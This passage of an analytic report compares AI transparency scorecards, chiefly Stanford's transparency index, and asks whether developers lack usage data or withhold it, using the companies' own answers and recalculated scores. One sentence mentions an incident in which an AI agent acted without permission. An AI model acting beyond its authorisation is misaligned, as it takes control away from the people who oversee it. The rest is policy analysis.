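| Consumer-focused (Meta, Midjourney) | 22.5 | 10% | 21% |
| Based in the United States (9) | 43.0 | 33% (17%) | 32% (16%) |
| Based elsewhere (4) | 35.5 | 5% | 21% |
| Company wrote the report (7) | 54.1 | 34% (12%) | 43% (26%) |
| Index team wrote the report (6) | 25.0 | 13% | 12% |

The team sorted companies' business models by whether they run a mobile app for the public, an API for their flagship model, or both. Companies with only an API score more than twice as high overall as those with both. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore ask for assurances about it, while ordinary consumers have less use for such information. Amazon is an exception, with one point for Usage Data and none for Impact. One invited company declined to take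 part because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to enterprises, although the three highest scorers do sell to enterprises.

In the 2025 results, the seven companies that run both their own app and their own API earned 11% of the Usage Data points, although they handle a great many queries directly and should have plenty to report. IBM, which says it has no usage data, earned 80%. Part of the gap arises because developers get credit for saying they have no access to the data, but that doesn't explain why companies with popular chat apps score so low.

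The difference in scores between US and non-US companies doesn't support strong conclusions. US companies score higher on both subdomains, but without IBM and Writer they score lower than non-US companies on Impact. AI21 Labs, the only non-US company that wrote its own report, earned five of the six Impact points outside the United States. Wan and colleagues searched mostly in English and acknowledge that they may have missed something, even though a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. They add that some of their questions may be based on Western ways of overseeing a company.

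Who writes the report affects the total more, because a company can include unpublished facts, such as its internal organisation chart. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive to begin with. To test this, the team took six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as released code or terms of use, where authorship should make no difference. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. So the groups differ in openness, but by much less than their totals suggest.

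The five companies other than IBM and Writer that wrote reports averaged 12% on Usage Data, almost the same as the 13% average for the six that didn't. Those five were given each question with a sample answer and had weeks to reply, so poor searching by the index team is not a good explanation for their low scores.

Developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points overall, compared with 35 for closed developers. On Usage Data, however, the open developers scored lower, at 20% compared with 28%, and IBM earned four of their five points in that category.

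### Whether being scored changes what companies do

The main evidence that the index leads companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. All eight returning companies improved, by 19 points on average. Some also changed documents that people use outside the index. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a standard description of a model) for its flagship, and Stability AI substantially revised one of its model cards.

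Bommasani and colleagues also tried a comparison borrowed from research on face recognition. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found gaps about as large as the first three had once had. This difference is good evidence that naming a company in an audit can lead it to change its product.

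The eight companies returning from the 2023 index averaged 58.3 in 2024, and the six new ones averaged 57.5. If being scored in 2023 had itself led companies to improve, the returning companies should have done clearly better than the newcomers. The comparison isn't clean, because all fourteen had volunteered and the newcomers could also read the 2023 indicators. Still, it suggests that the improvement came more from asking companies to fill in a report than from their having received a low score.

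Most of the new information was about the human labour used to prepare training data, the computing power used in training, and how usage policies work. Several companies raised their labour scores by stating that they used no outside workers. Companies disclosed little more about downstream use than before, and the eight returning companies together gained three Impact points.

Participation then fell, from 74% of the companies that the team approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The 2025 list included companies that the team had not approached before, such as Apple and Nvidia. But at least four companies that had written a report in 2024 did not write one in 2025 (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI), and no new company volunteered. Anthropic did discuss its scores with the team at length, while Microsoft declined to take part at all.

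Interest probably faded because a company that stays away may get no score, as happened to Microsoft, while one that takes part risks a published low score. In 2025 the index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top.

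In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company advertises its 95 as the highest score in the index's history, 23 points ahead of the next model. It attributes the result to making transparency a guiding principle from the start. That may be true of how it built the model, but IBM had no Impact points in 2024 and six in 2025, and most of the questions changed between those years. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's 2025 answers follow the format of the samples in the team's template. The index probably changes what a company writes down if it wants the publicity, but there is much less evidence that it leads companies to publish usage figures they were keeping private.

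Scores in future editions may be harder to interpret. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team deliberately matched its 2025 indicators to the official template. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise as a result. The law requires little other public disclosure from developers, so if those scores rise while scores on use do not, the increase should be attributed to the law rather than the index.

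## Other scorecards that ask about use and monitoring

Several other groups score AI companies, mostly on how safely they build and release their models. Their questions touch on what happens after release, but none of the four scorecards below includes a question about how many people use a model, so they can't show whether companies disclose as little about use as the Stanford index suggests. They do offer some evidence on whether companies monitor use at all, which matters because a company can only withhold information it has.

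### Who scores, and how

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, from July, grades nine companies from A+ to F. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts grades the companies by domain rather than by indicator. Each panellist decides how much each indicator should count.

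Another non-profit, SaferAI, scores safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. It considers only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for good practice described elsewhere. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the figures here describe the 2025 frameworks.

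Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what 16 companies had done about eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement, but does not score them. It records public information about each agent in 45 fields and notes where the researchers found none.

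| Scorecard | Method | Items closest to downstream use |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Expert grades for six domains | Major safety incidents and the company's response; military use; reporting of serious incidents to governments and other companies |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Percentages on 65 criteria | Safeguards against misuse, which can include usage monitoring; monitoring for new risks after release |
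| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Appropriate and inappropriate uses; sharing of information on risks; rewards for reporting flaws; trust and safety teams |
| Staufer and colleagues | Survey of documentation, 45 fields | Types of customer; advertised uses; usage monitoring; known incidents |

### Monitoring after release

SaferAI's criteria come closest to assessing whether a developer monitors how people use its model. Stelling and colleagues count usage monitoring as one possible safeguard against misuse, along with measures such as input and output filters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40% on these safeguards, and the other nine companies scored between 10% and 30%. OpenAI scored highest, at 75%, for describing how effective the safeguards need to be, because it names detection of harmful use as one of its targets. No company scored above 10% for giving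 a measurable target, such as the share of attacks that must fail.

Companies scored worse on monitoring for novel risks after release, with nine of the twelve at 10% or less. Most frameworks cover only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer could follow its framework fully and never notice that hospitals were using its model to draft discharge letters, or that the letters contained errors.

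These results bear on whether developers lack usage data or withhold it. A company that can detect harmful requests on its own API can probably count them too, so a promise to monitor use there makes it harder to believe that the company has no figures. But a filter that detects only requests for weapons recipes doesn't sort the remaining queries by purpose. A company can also earn SaferAI's credit for the promise without publishing any results.

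The AI Agent Index also has a field called "usage monitoring and statistics". Staufer and colleagues report that 12 of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach a limit. The field seems to be mainly about what customers can see of their own activity. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the entry records that users can see how much context they have used, meaning how much text the model is working with. The developers of those 12 agents may therefore still keep detailed records of use.

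### Misuse, incidents and enforcement

The White House study's findings on rules for users are much the same as the Stanford index's. The table shows how many companies earned each of the most relevant points from Wang and colleagues.

| Indicator | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports inappropriate uses of its model | 15 |
| Reports appropriate uses of its model | 12 |
| Shares non-public information on risks with other companies | 9 |
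| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Includes AI systems in an existing scheme of rewards for reporting flaws | 7 |
| Has set up new rewards, contests or prizes for reporting flaws | 4 |
| Shares non-public information on risks with government | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |

Apple was the only company that did not report inappropriate uses. A list of prohibited uses, such as Adobe's, was enough to earn the point. The indicator closest to enforcement covers trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection satisfied it, partly by authorising their teams to block malicious users. None of the 30 indicators covers how often a company acts against users who break its rules.

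The items on information sharing concern what companies tell each other and governments in private, so regulators could know much about misuse that the public doesn't. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments by agreeing to let a US agency test their models for risks, and such tests don't reveal what customers do.

The Future of Life Institute added its indicators on major incidents and military use in 2026. They belong to a domain called Current Harms, where Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Mistral an F. Four of that domain's nine indicators are safety benchmark results, so the grade is a poor guide to how a company handles misuse. The Information Sharing grade is also a poor guide, because only one of its ten indicators covers the reporting of serious incidents. Anthropic's B+ there is largely due to its publishing the instructions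 and intended behaviour of its models. The institute praises OpenAI for its regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, but doesn't grade them separately.

Unlike the Stanford team, the institute also uses news reports and lawsuits. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used its model Grok to create sexual images of minors. A company can therefore lose marks for harmful use that it never disclosed. That is fair as a judgement of safety, but it may discourage disclosure, because a company that describes its own incidents gives reviewers more to criticise. The indicator also covers the company's response, which partly offsets this problem. Reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which an agent had acted without permission.

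The military indicator led to the only case in these four scorecards where a developer's chief executive discusses whether he knew how a customer used a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, interviewers asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He may have known the military's general procedures, but outsiders can't check a claim of compliance from someone who doesn't know the details of the use. The case suggests that a developer can lack information about how even its most consequential customers use its models.

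### Users, sectors and applications

Only the AI Agent Index has a general question about who the users are, and it covers only types of customer, such as individuals, governments, or businesses of a certain size or industry. The entry for Claude Code, "End user and enterprise customers for coding and prototyping", answers the question without giving the number of users or their share by industry. The Future of Life Institute's military indicator covers a single sector. Wang and colleagues' items on appropriate and inappropriate use cover what a company recommends or forbids, and SaferAI scores promises in policy documents, which would not normally contain sales or user figures.

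Staufer and colleagues also recorded what companies advertise their agents for. Companies advertised 12 of the 30 agents for research and summarising, 11 for automating business tasks, and 7 for operating websites or other software. Advertising is a weak guide to actual use, and the researchers say that basic questions, including which fields people deploy agents in, have no clear public answer. To test for public interest, they used web searches and the "stars" that programmers give to projects on GitHub as substitutes for user numbers. Claude Code, for example, had 348,625 searches in its peak month.

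Their work does show that outsiders can also learn about applications by starting from a product and finding out which model it runs on. Almost all 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the agents that businesses build with HubSpot's software run only on OpenAI models. With enough of this work, outsiders could compile a partial list of the products that depend on each model without its developer's help. However, they would mostly find prominent products. The researchers considered 95 candidates and kept agents that were widely searched for or came from valuable or well-known companies, so they would have left out a small firm's tool for hospital letters. Outsiders also couldn't tell from a list of products how much people use each one.

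### Why the rankings differ

Ten of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Stanford index also have a score from at least one of the other three scoring instruments. The last column combines Stanford's Usage Data and Impact points.

| Company | Future of Life Institute (of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Stanford total (of 100) | Stanford points on use (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
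| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | 46 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | 35 | 2 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – | 26 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – | 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | – | 32 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 18 | 1 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 67% | 39 | 1 |
| IBM | – | – | 53% | 95 | 10 |

The Future of Life Institute and the Stanford team rank the eight companies they both cover in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a company's two positions and *n* is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. The correlation with the points on use alone is 0.78.

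The scores matter more than the ranking, though, because seven of those eight companies earned two or fewer of Stanford's 12 points on use. OpenAI and Google rank near the top on safety practice because they test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish safety frameworks and do safety research, and none of that requires them to disclose who their customers are.

IBM is the clearest case of the reverse, leading the Stanford index by a wide margin but scoring lowest on the White House commitments among the six companies that appear in both. The difference in dates doesn't explain this, since IBM also led those six in Stanford's 2024 edition. Wang and colleagues gave IBM none of the eight points available for the promises to test models by attacking them, keep model weights secure and reward people who report flaws. Some other points came largely from membership of the Frontier Model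 Forum, which includes the other five companies but not IBM. By contrast, IBM received credit on Stanford's questions about use for several statements that it had no access to the data.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank Meta and Google in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and more detail on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated". The other assessments also count research and model documentation, where Google does better. A gap of one percentage point is also too small to mean much on a scale that involves judgement. Meta earned only one of Stanford's points on use, so a company can promise relatively detailed monitoring and still disclose almost nothing about what it finds.

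A low score on most Stanford indicators means that the company did not disclose something, while a low score from the Future of Life Institute may reflect either poor disclosure or poor practice. The institute acknowledges that its reviewers find it hard to tell the two apart because companies control most of the evidence.

### How independent the scorecards are

When the scorecards agree, they are often relying on the same documents. SaferAI scores Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's panel also uses it as evidence, and the AI Agent Index lists it, although the three don't always use the same version. If Anthropic left something out of that document, all three could miss it.

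The scorecards also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its domain on safety frameworks, and its Current Harms domain uses benchmarks from the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the 2023 Stanford index, and two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, are also among that index's main authors. Their finding that 15 of 16 companies publish which uses they prohibit therefore adds little independent support to Stanford's high scores for acceptable use policies. Staufer and colleagues are more independent, although they treated inclusion in the 2024 Stanford index as one sign that a developer mattered, and Klyman commented on a draft.

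The Future of Life Institute is in the best position to obtain unpublished information, because it surveys companies as well as reading what they publish. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. But its 35 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, companies' internal use of their own models and their safety practices, so a company could answer all of them without saying who its customers were.

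## How companies answered the questions about use

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 all received the same twelve questions on Usage Data and Impact, for a total of 84 answers, counting blanks. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes each answer with its score and the scorers' reason. A score of 0 can mean that the company left the answer blank, refused to answer or gave a large figure in the wrong format, and a score of 1 can mean that it said it had nothing to report. The answers are therefore better evidence than the scores on whether developers lack usage data or withhold it.

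### Four kinds of answer

In the table below, I (information) means the company offered any facts in reply, even if the scorers found them inadequate or irrelevant. N (no access) means the company said it doesn't have the information. R (refusal) means it openly declined to answer, with or without a reason. B means it left the answer blank, and a plus sign marks a point.

| Indicator | IBM | Writer | AI21 Labs | Google | Amazon | OpenAI | Meta |
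|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels with usage data | N+ | B+ | I | I | I+ | B | I |
| Amount of usage | N+ | N+ | R | I | R | B | B |
| Classification of usage data | N+ | N+ | R | R | R | B | B |
| Data retention and deletion policy | I+ | I+ | I+ | I | I | I+ | B |
| Geographic statistics | I | N+ | I | I | R | B | B |
| Internal products and services | I+ | I+ | I+ | R | R | I+ | I |
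| External products and services | N+ | N+ | R | N+ | I | B | B |
| Users of internal products and services | N+ | I+ | I | I | R | B | I |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | I+ | I+ | I+ | R | R | B | B |
| Enterprise users | N | I+ | R+ | R | R | B | B |
| Government use | R+ | I | R+ | R | R | B | B |
| Benefits assessment | I+ | I+ | I+ | I+ | I | I | I+ |

Some answers mix two kinds. Amazon, for example, refused to list the internal services that use its Nova models but mentioned that its assistant Alexa+ uses them. The next table counts each answer by its main content, with the points earned in brackets.

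| Company | Information | No access | Open refusal | No answer | Total points (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 (4) | 6 (5) | 1 (1) | 0 | 10 |
| Writer | 7 (6) | 4 (4) | 0 | 1 (1) | 11 |
| AI21 Labs | 7 (4) | 0 | 5 (2) | 0 | 6 |
| Google | 6 (1) | 1 (1) | 5 (0) | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 4 (1) | 0 | 8 (0) | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 (2) | 0 | 0 | 9 (0) | 2 |
| Meta | 4 (1) | 0 | 0 | 8 (0) | 1 |
| All seven | 36 (19) | 11 (10) | 19 (3) | 18 (1) | 33 |

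Companies were most likely to earn a point when they said they did not have the information. Ten of the eleven answers of this kind earned the point, compared with 19 of the 36 that offered information. Google was the only company to give any figures on the amount of usage, but it did not earn that point. Only IBM and Writer did, and neither gave figures. On geographic statistics, IBM, AI21 Labs and Google each offered some information and scored 0, while Writer offered none and scored 1.

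The scorers were also strict about the form of an answer. Meta reported a billion monthly users of its Meta AI assistant but did not break the number down by app. AI21 Labs reported tens of millions of users of its writing tool Wordtune but did not give the number to one significant figure. Google reported 400 million monthly users of its Gemini app, but under a different question. None of the three earned a point for these figures, while Writer earned one for its figure of about 40,000.

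Writer's answers are the hardest to classify. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the reply on amount, categories and geography is "No disclosure to company", which probably means that customers don't pass the data on. The entry on distribution channels reads only "Not disclosed", which seems to be the standard text for empty fields in these reports, so the table counts it as a blank. The scorers gave each of the four entries a point, with the note "Company acknowledges no disclosure". They wrote the same note beside all eight of Amazon's refusals and four of Google's, but gave those 0. Writer does not publish usage by country, despite its full marks for Usage Data.

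### Silence in the reports the index team wrote

The other six reports, on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, contain 72 scores on the same questions, of which 63 are zeros. A zero in these reports means that the index team found nothing public that met the standard, so it shouldn't be grouped with the blanks that OpenAI and Meta left. The company may have no data, may be withholding it, or may have published something that the team missed or judged insufficient. A company that only reviews a draft doesn't have to answer each question, so nobody can tell which questions it would have declined.

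Companies that don't answer the questionnaire can also disclose information publicly. Wan and colleagues observe that Anthropic, which wrote no report, earned every point that OpenAI did except those for data retention and rewards for reporting flaws. It also earned points that OpenAI did not.

Companies that wrote no report also had less chance to earn points by saying they couldn't see how their models were used. DeepSeek releases its weights, so it can't see much of what people do with its models on their own machines. If it had said so in a report, it might have earned several of the points that IBM did. Part of the gap between DeepSeek's 0 and IBM's 10 therefore comes from IBM having written a report when DeepSeek didn't.

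### IBM's missing data

IBM gave the same reply to the three questions on channels, amount and categories of use. It said that it has no external usage data for its Granite models through any distribution channel, and that its own terms prevent it from seeing usage on watsonx.ai, a platform it owns and runs. It also said that it has no metrics on customers' products and doesn't know how many people use its own products each month. These five answers earned IBM five of its ten points. It earned a sixth point by saying that it couldn't share details of government contracts without the customers' consent.

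IBM earned the remaining four points for information it disclosed. It described its data retention policy, listed seven of its products that contain Granite, explained that its own channels serve only businesses, and gave two customer stories with numbers. In one of them, the U.S. Open tennis tournament produced 220% more match reports with Granite's help.

IBM cannot collect some of the missing data, because anyone can download Granite and run it privately, and many customers run IBM's software on their own premises.

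On watsonx.ai, though, the lack of data is partly IBM's choice, because IBM wrote the terms. It promises customers that it does not "monitor or log foundation model input", and a bank or hospital may refuse to buy without that promise. But the promise covers only the text that customers send, and IBM doesn't explain in its answer why the terms would also rule out a monthly count.

IBM's answer may still be accurate, because the index counts only data that a developer can use for its own purposes. If IBM's accountants hold billing records that the Granite team is not allowed to analyse, IBM has "no access" by the index's definition, even though people at the company know roughly how much customers use Granite. The public would normally take "no access" to mean that nobody at IBM knows.

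Two of IBM's other answers suggest that it knows more than the no-access answers imply. It wrote that most usage on watsonx.ai is in the United States. It may have based this on customers' addresses or the location of its data centres, but either source is a record of some kind. IBM also said it had no user counts because customers run many of its products on their own premises, but it gave no separate explanation for the products it hosts itself.

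The scorers rejected IBM's argument only once, on the question about its five largest business customers, because IBM could identify them from its revenue. Their reasoning is hard to dispute, and IBM had written three questions earlier that it knows who its clients are.

Amazon develops the Nova models and sells them through Bedrock, its cloud platform. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, the company told the Stanford team that Nova's developers receive no usage data from Bedrock but do receive it from the website nova.amazon.com. When the team then asked for amounts, Amazon replied that it does not publicly disclose usage statistics.

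Amazon earned one point on the first three questions and IBM earned three, but Amazon's answers are more useful. Amazon distinguished a channel that the model's developers can see from one they can't, and it didn't imply that the whole company lacks the figures.

### Google's figures

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains the most detailed answer on the amount of usage. Google wrote that its products and APIs were processing over 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, about 50 times as many as in early 2024. It repeated its figure of 400 million monthly users for the Gemini app. It also said that over 7 million developers were building with Gemini and that usage on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models, had grown 40-fold. The scorers gave the answer 0 because Google had not reported usage for each product in the same unit.

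That decision is defensible. The token total covers all of Google's products and APIs, so it doesn't show how much people use the flagship, Gemini 2.5. It also can't be converted into queries without knowing the average query length. 480 trillion tokens would be 480 billion queries at 1,000 tokens each, or 48 billion at 10,000. A competition regulator couldn't tell from these figures whether most usage comes through the app or through other companies' software.

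Google said its "complex and varied product portfolio" makes it challenging to use one metric. But elsewhere in its answers, the company lists only three distribution channels for the model: the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google AI Studio, a site for programmers. It could hardly have produced a total in tokens without counting them across its products, so it could probably have given a token figure for each channel. The written rule specifies queries, but the scorers' comment mentions only a common metric, so they may have accepted tokens.

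Another weakness of the figures Google gave is that every trend in them is upward. When asked how many people use each of its main products, Google cited growth of over 200% in active users of AI Studio and the Gemini API, a figure from a call with investors, and gave no starting number. A company that chooses which figures to release will tend to choose flattering ones, so the public may not hear about a product whose usage is falling.

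Google earned one of its two points by saying that it has no metrics on external products. In the same sentence, it mentioned a published list of more than 600 ways organisations use its generative AI. The two statements are consistent because the list covers only customers who agreed to publicity and doesn't identify the five products that use the model most. But the list does show that Google can find out what a customer has built when it has a reason to ask.

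### What billing records can reveal

Google and IBM both sell access to their models, so they must have some record of who pays them. Such records would help more with some of the index's questions than with others. Suppose the company that makes the tool for hospital discharge letters rents a model directly from its developer and pays by the token. The developer's bill would normally list the account holder, the model, the volume, the dates and perhaps the region of the data centre.

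| Question | What billing records can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | Tokens or requests on accounts that pay by volume | Downloaded models, and software under a flat licence |
| Geographic statistics | The customer's billing country | Where the hospitals are |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | Revenue from each type of account | Private individuals who use a business customer's product |
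| Enterprise users | The largest customers by revenue | Customers who buy through another company's platform |
| External products and services | The product, if the customer is known to sell only one | Which of several products accounts for the usage, and who uses it |
| Classification of usage data | Almost nothing | The purpose of each query |

By this test, Google's claim that it has no access to information about external products is fairly credible. If a bank spends heavily on Gemini, the bill doesn't show whether the bank used it for fraud detection or a customer chatbot. Google could ask its biggest customers what they have built, but its own financial records don't contain the answer. Its reply about the customers themselves fits this explanation, because it declined to name them but didn't claim not to know who they were.

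IBM's answer that it has no access to the information is more convincing for categories of use than for the amount of use, at least among customers who pay by volume on watsonx.ai. To categorize use, IBM would have to read customers' queries or sort them automatically.

Developers also learn about customers' products by working with the customers. Writer said that it sees only "broad use case data and usage analytics", but that its staff sometimes get temporary access to a customer's system to help set up AI agents. It doesn't collect data for metrics on those occasions. Its employees may therefore know a good deal about particular products without the company having any statistics about them, which is probably common among firms that sell to businesses.

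### The scores without no-access points

The table below shows recalculated scores in the two subdomains for the companies that wrote their own reports. The middle column under each heading excludes points for no-access answers. The last column counts only points for information, so it also excludes the point Writer received for a blank answer and the three points for citing customers' confidentiality.

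| Company | Usage Data: published | Without no-access points | Information only | Impact: published | Without no-access points | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 80% | 20% | 20% | 86% | 57% | 43% |
| Writer | 100% | 40% | 20% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| AI21 Labs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 71% | 71% | 43% |
| Google | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Amazon | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
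| OpenAI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 14% | 43% | 35% | 29% |

Without the no-access points, the average for Usage Data falls by half, and IBM and Writer lose almost all of their large lead in that subdomain. If the scores in the six team-written reports are unchanged, the average for all thirteen companies drops from 25% to 15% on Usage Data and from 29% to 24% on Impact. IBM would lose five points but still have the highest total in the index, at 90.

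Only five Usage Data points remain if we count just those awarded for disclosing information. Four are for data retention policies, and Amazon earned the fifth by identifying which of its channels supplies usage data. So none of the seven companies earned a point in that subdomain by publishing how much people use its model, what they use it for, or where they use it.

The Impact scores hold up better, though 5 of the 14 remaining points are for figures on the model's benefits, which companies have good reason to advertise. All seven companies answered the question about benefits. The scorers accepted AI21 Labs' customer stories, in which one client found the new model 21% more precise than its predecessor. They rejected OpenAI's statement that o3 makes 20% fewer major errors than an earlier model, saying that benefits should come from real-world tasks. OpenAI, however, had attributed the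 figure to outside experts' evaluations on such tasks. Of the other nine points, four are for naming the developer's own products and three are for the split between consumers and businesses. Writer earned the last two, for its user count and a description of its largest customers.

Taking points away is harsh on a company that has no data. The alternative is to leave those questions out of its score. IBM would then have one of two remaining points on Usage Data (50%) and four of five on Impact (80%). That would be fairer if IBM's statements are true, but a percentage based on two questions is nearly meaningless, and a company could raise its score by declaring more questions unanswerable.

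### The reasons companies gave

Companies gave no reason for 15 of the 19 refusals, including all eight of Amazon's. Google gave a reason for only one of its five refusals on use, though it had explained several times why it withholds details of its training data, arguing that they could help attackers.

Customer confidentiality was the most common reason companies gave for withholding information. IBM cited it for government contracts, and AI21 cited it for both government contracts and its five largest business customers in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*. The scorers accepted all three answers. The reason is strong when a contract forbids disclosure, because the developer would break its word by disclosing and could be sued. A customer may not want competitors to learn which model it depends on, and a security agency may not want anyone to know.

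Writer answered without naming its customers. It described its top five as a global beauty brand, two global financial services companies, a global consultancy and a global insurer. This answer earned the point and showed that large financial firms are among its biggest users. AI21 Labs could probably have described its own customers in the same way without breaching confidentiality agreements, unless those agreements are unusually strict.

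Confidentiality agreements also allow companies to disclose totals, such as the number of government customers or their share of revenue. Writer said it has an "immaterial" number of government users, including US state governments and some foreign bodies. This was more than IBM or AI21 Labs disclosed, but Writer was the only one of the three that didn't receive the point for government use. The scorers objected that it had neither listed its top five government users nor explained why it left them out.

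The only explicit reason Google gave was "business confidentiality", which it cited for not disclosing metrics on its own products that use the model. Its best argument would be that a rival could use a ranking of products by usage to see which of Google's AI features people want and copy those first. If Google published the figures regularly, the rival could also see which features were growing and, with an estimate of the cost per query, work out roughly what each one costs to run.

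This argument is reasonable for detailed or frequent figures, but it doesn't justify withholding a list of products. OpenAI named ChatGPT's paid plans and its Deep Research tool, and IBM named seven products "in no particular order". Both companies earned the point without giving any metric, because their lists were complete. Google may have too many products to list them all easily, but it had already published user numbers for its most prominent one, so it doesn't treat all such figures as secret.

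Comparisons with Writer and AI21 Labs also have limits. A small company may publish its user numbers because it needs the attention, and it has less to lose if competitors read them. Writer can safely report 40,000 users, but Google may not be able to safely report usage for every product.

Google's difficulty with a common metric is real, because queries differ so much in size. User counts are no better for comparing an app with an API, because one API customer may serve millions of people. Google declined to rank its distribution channels for a similar reason, saying their audiences aren't comparable.

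No other company in this group tested the argument by publishing queries per channel. Google's own total in tokens is the best evidence against the argument. Google could also have reported each channel in a suitable unit, such as users for the app and tokens for Vertex AI, and told readers not to add the figures up. The scorers would probably still have given Google 0, which is a fault in the rule, but the public would have learned more.

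### What a company's word can prove

A company that refuses to disclose data may not have the data. When Amazon wrote that it discloses no dataset sorting Nova queries into categories, it may have been withholding one, or it may never have made one. But when Amazon and Google refused to name their largest customers, they were almost certainly withholding information that they had or could compile from their sales records.

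Nobody audits the no-access answers. The index team can't inspect a company's systems, but it can compare the company's answers with one another. When Writer said that it does not reduce risks through training in the way one question described, the scorers refused the point because Writer had said elsewhere that it used training for that purpose. They didn't make the same comparison for IBM's remark about usage in the United States or Writer's mention of usage analytics.

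The most reliable statements are those a company had no incentive to make. AI21 Labs wrote "We have access to usage data" but answered "Not Disclosed" to the questions about amounts and categories. It scored 0 on all three questions and would probably have scored 3 if it had claimed to have no data, so there is little reason to doubt that it has the data. Amazon confirmed that Nova's developers have data from nova.amazon.com but declined to say how much people use the site. Both companies are therefore withholding data on at least one channel.

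Blank answers are weaker evidence, but a company's other answers can help interpret them. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta named its "Family of Apps" as the source of its usage data and left the amount blank. OpenAI left both questions blank. But in its answer on data retention, which Stanford CRFM also published, OpenAI said it keeps API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, unless they qualify for an exemption or the law requires longer storage. A company that stores queries for a month can count them, even if it doesn't know which products they came from.

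## Usage studies that developers have published

A developer that stores queries can easily count them, but for years it was much harder to find out what they were about. No company has enough staff to read millions of messages a day, and users would object if one tried. Developers now use language models to sort the conversations, and some have published the results. These studies are evidence of what a developer can know about downstream use, so they help interpret the blanks and refusals in the Stanford reports.

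### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude without having staff read their conversations. In an invented example, a doctor pastes notes into Claude's public app and asks for a discharge letter for a named patient with a new hip.

| Step | What Clio does | The doctor's conversation |
|---|---|---|
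| Extract features | A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code records things like the number of turns. | "Draft a hospital discharge letter" |
| Cluster | Software converts each description into a list of numbers and groups descriptions with similar numbers. | Joins other requests for clinical letters |
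| Suppress small groups | Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. | Disappears if only a handful of people make such requests |
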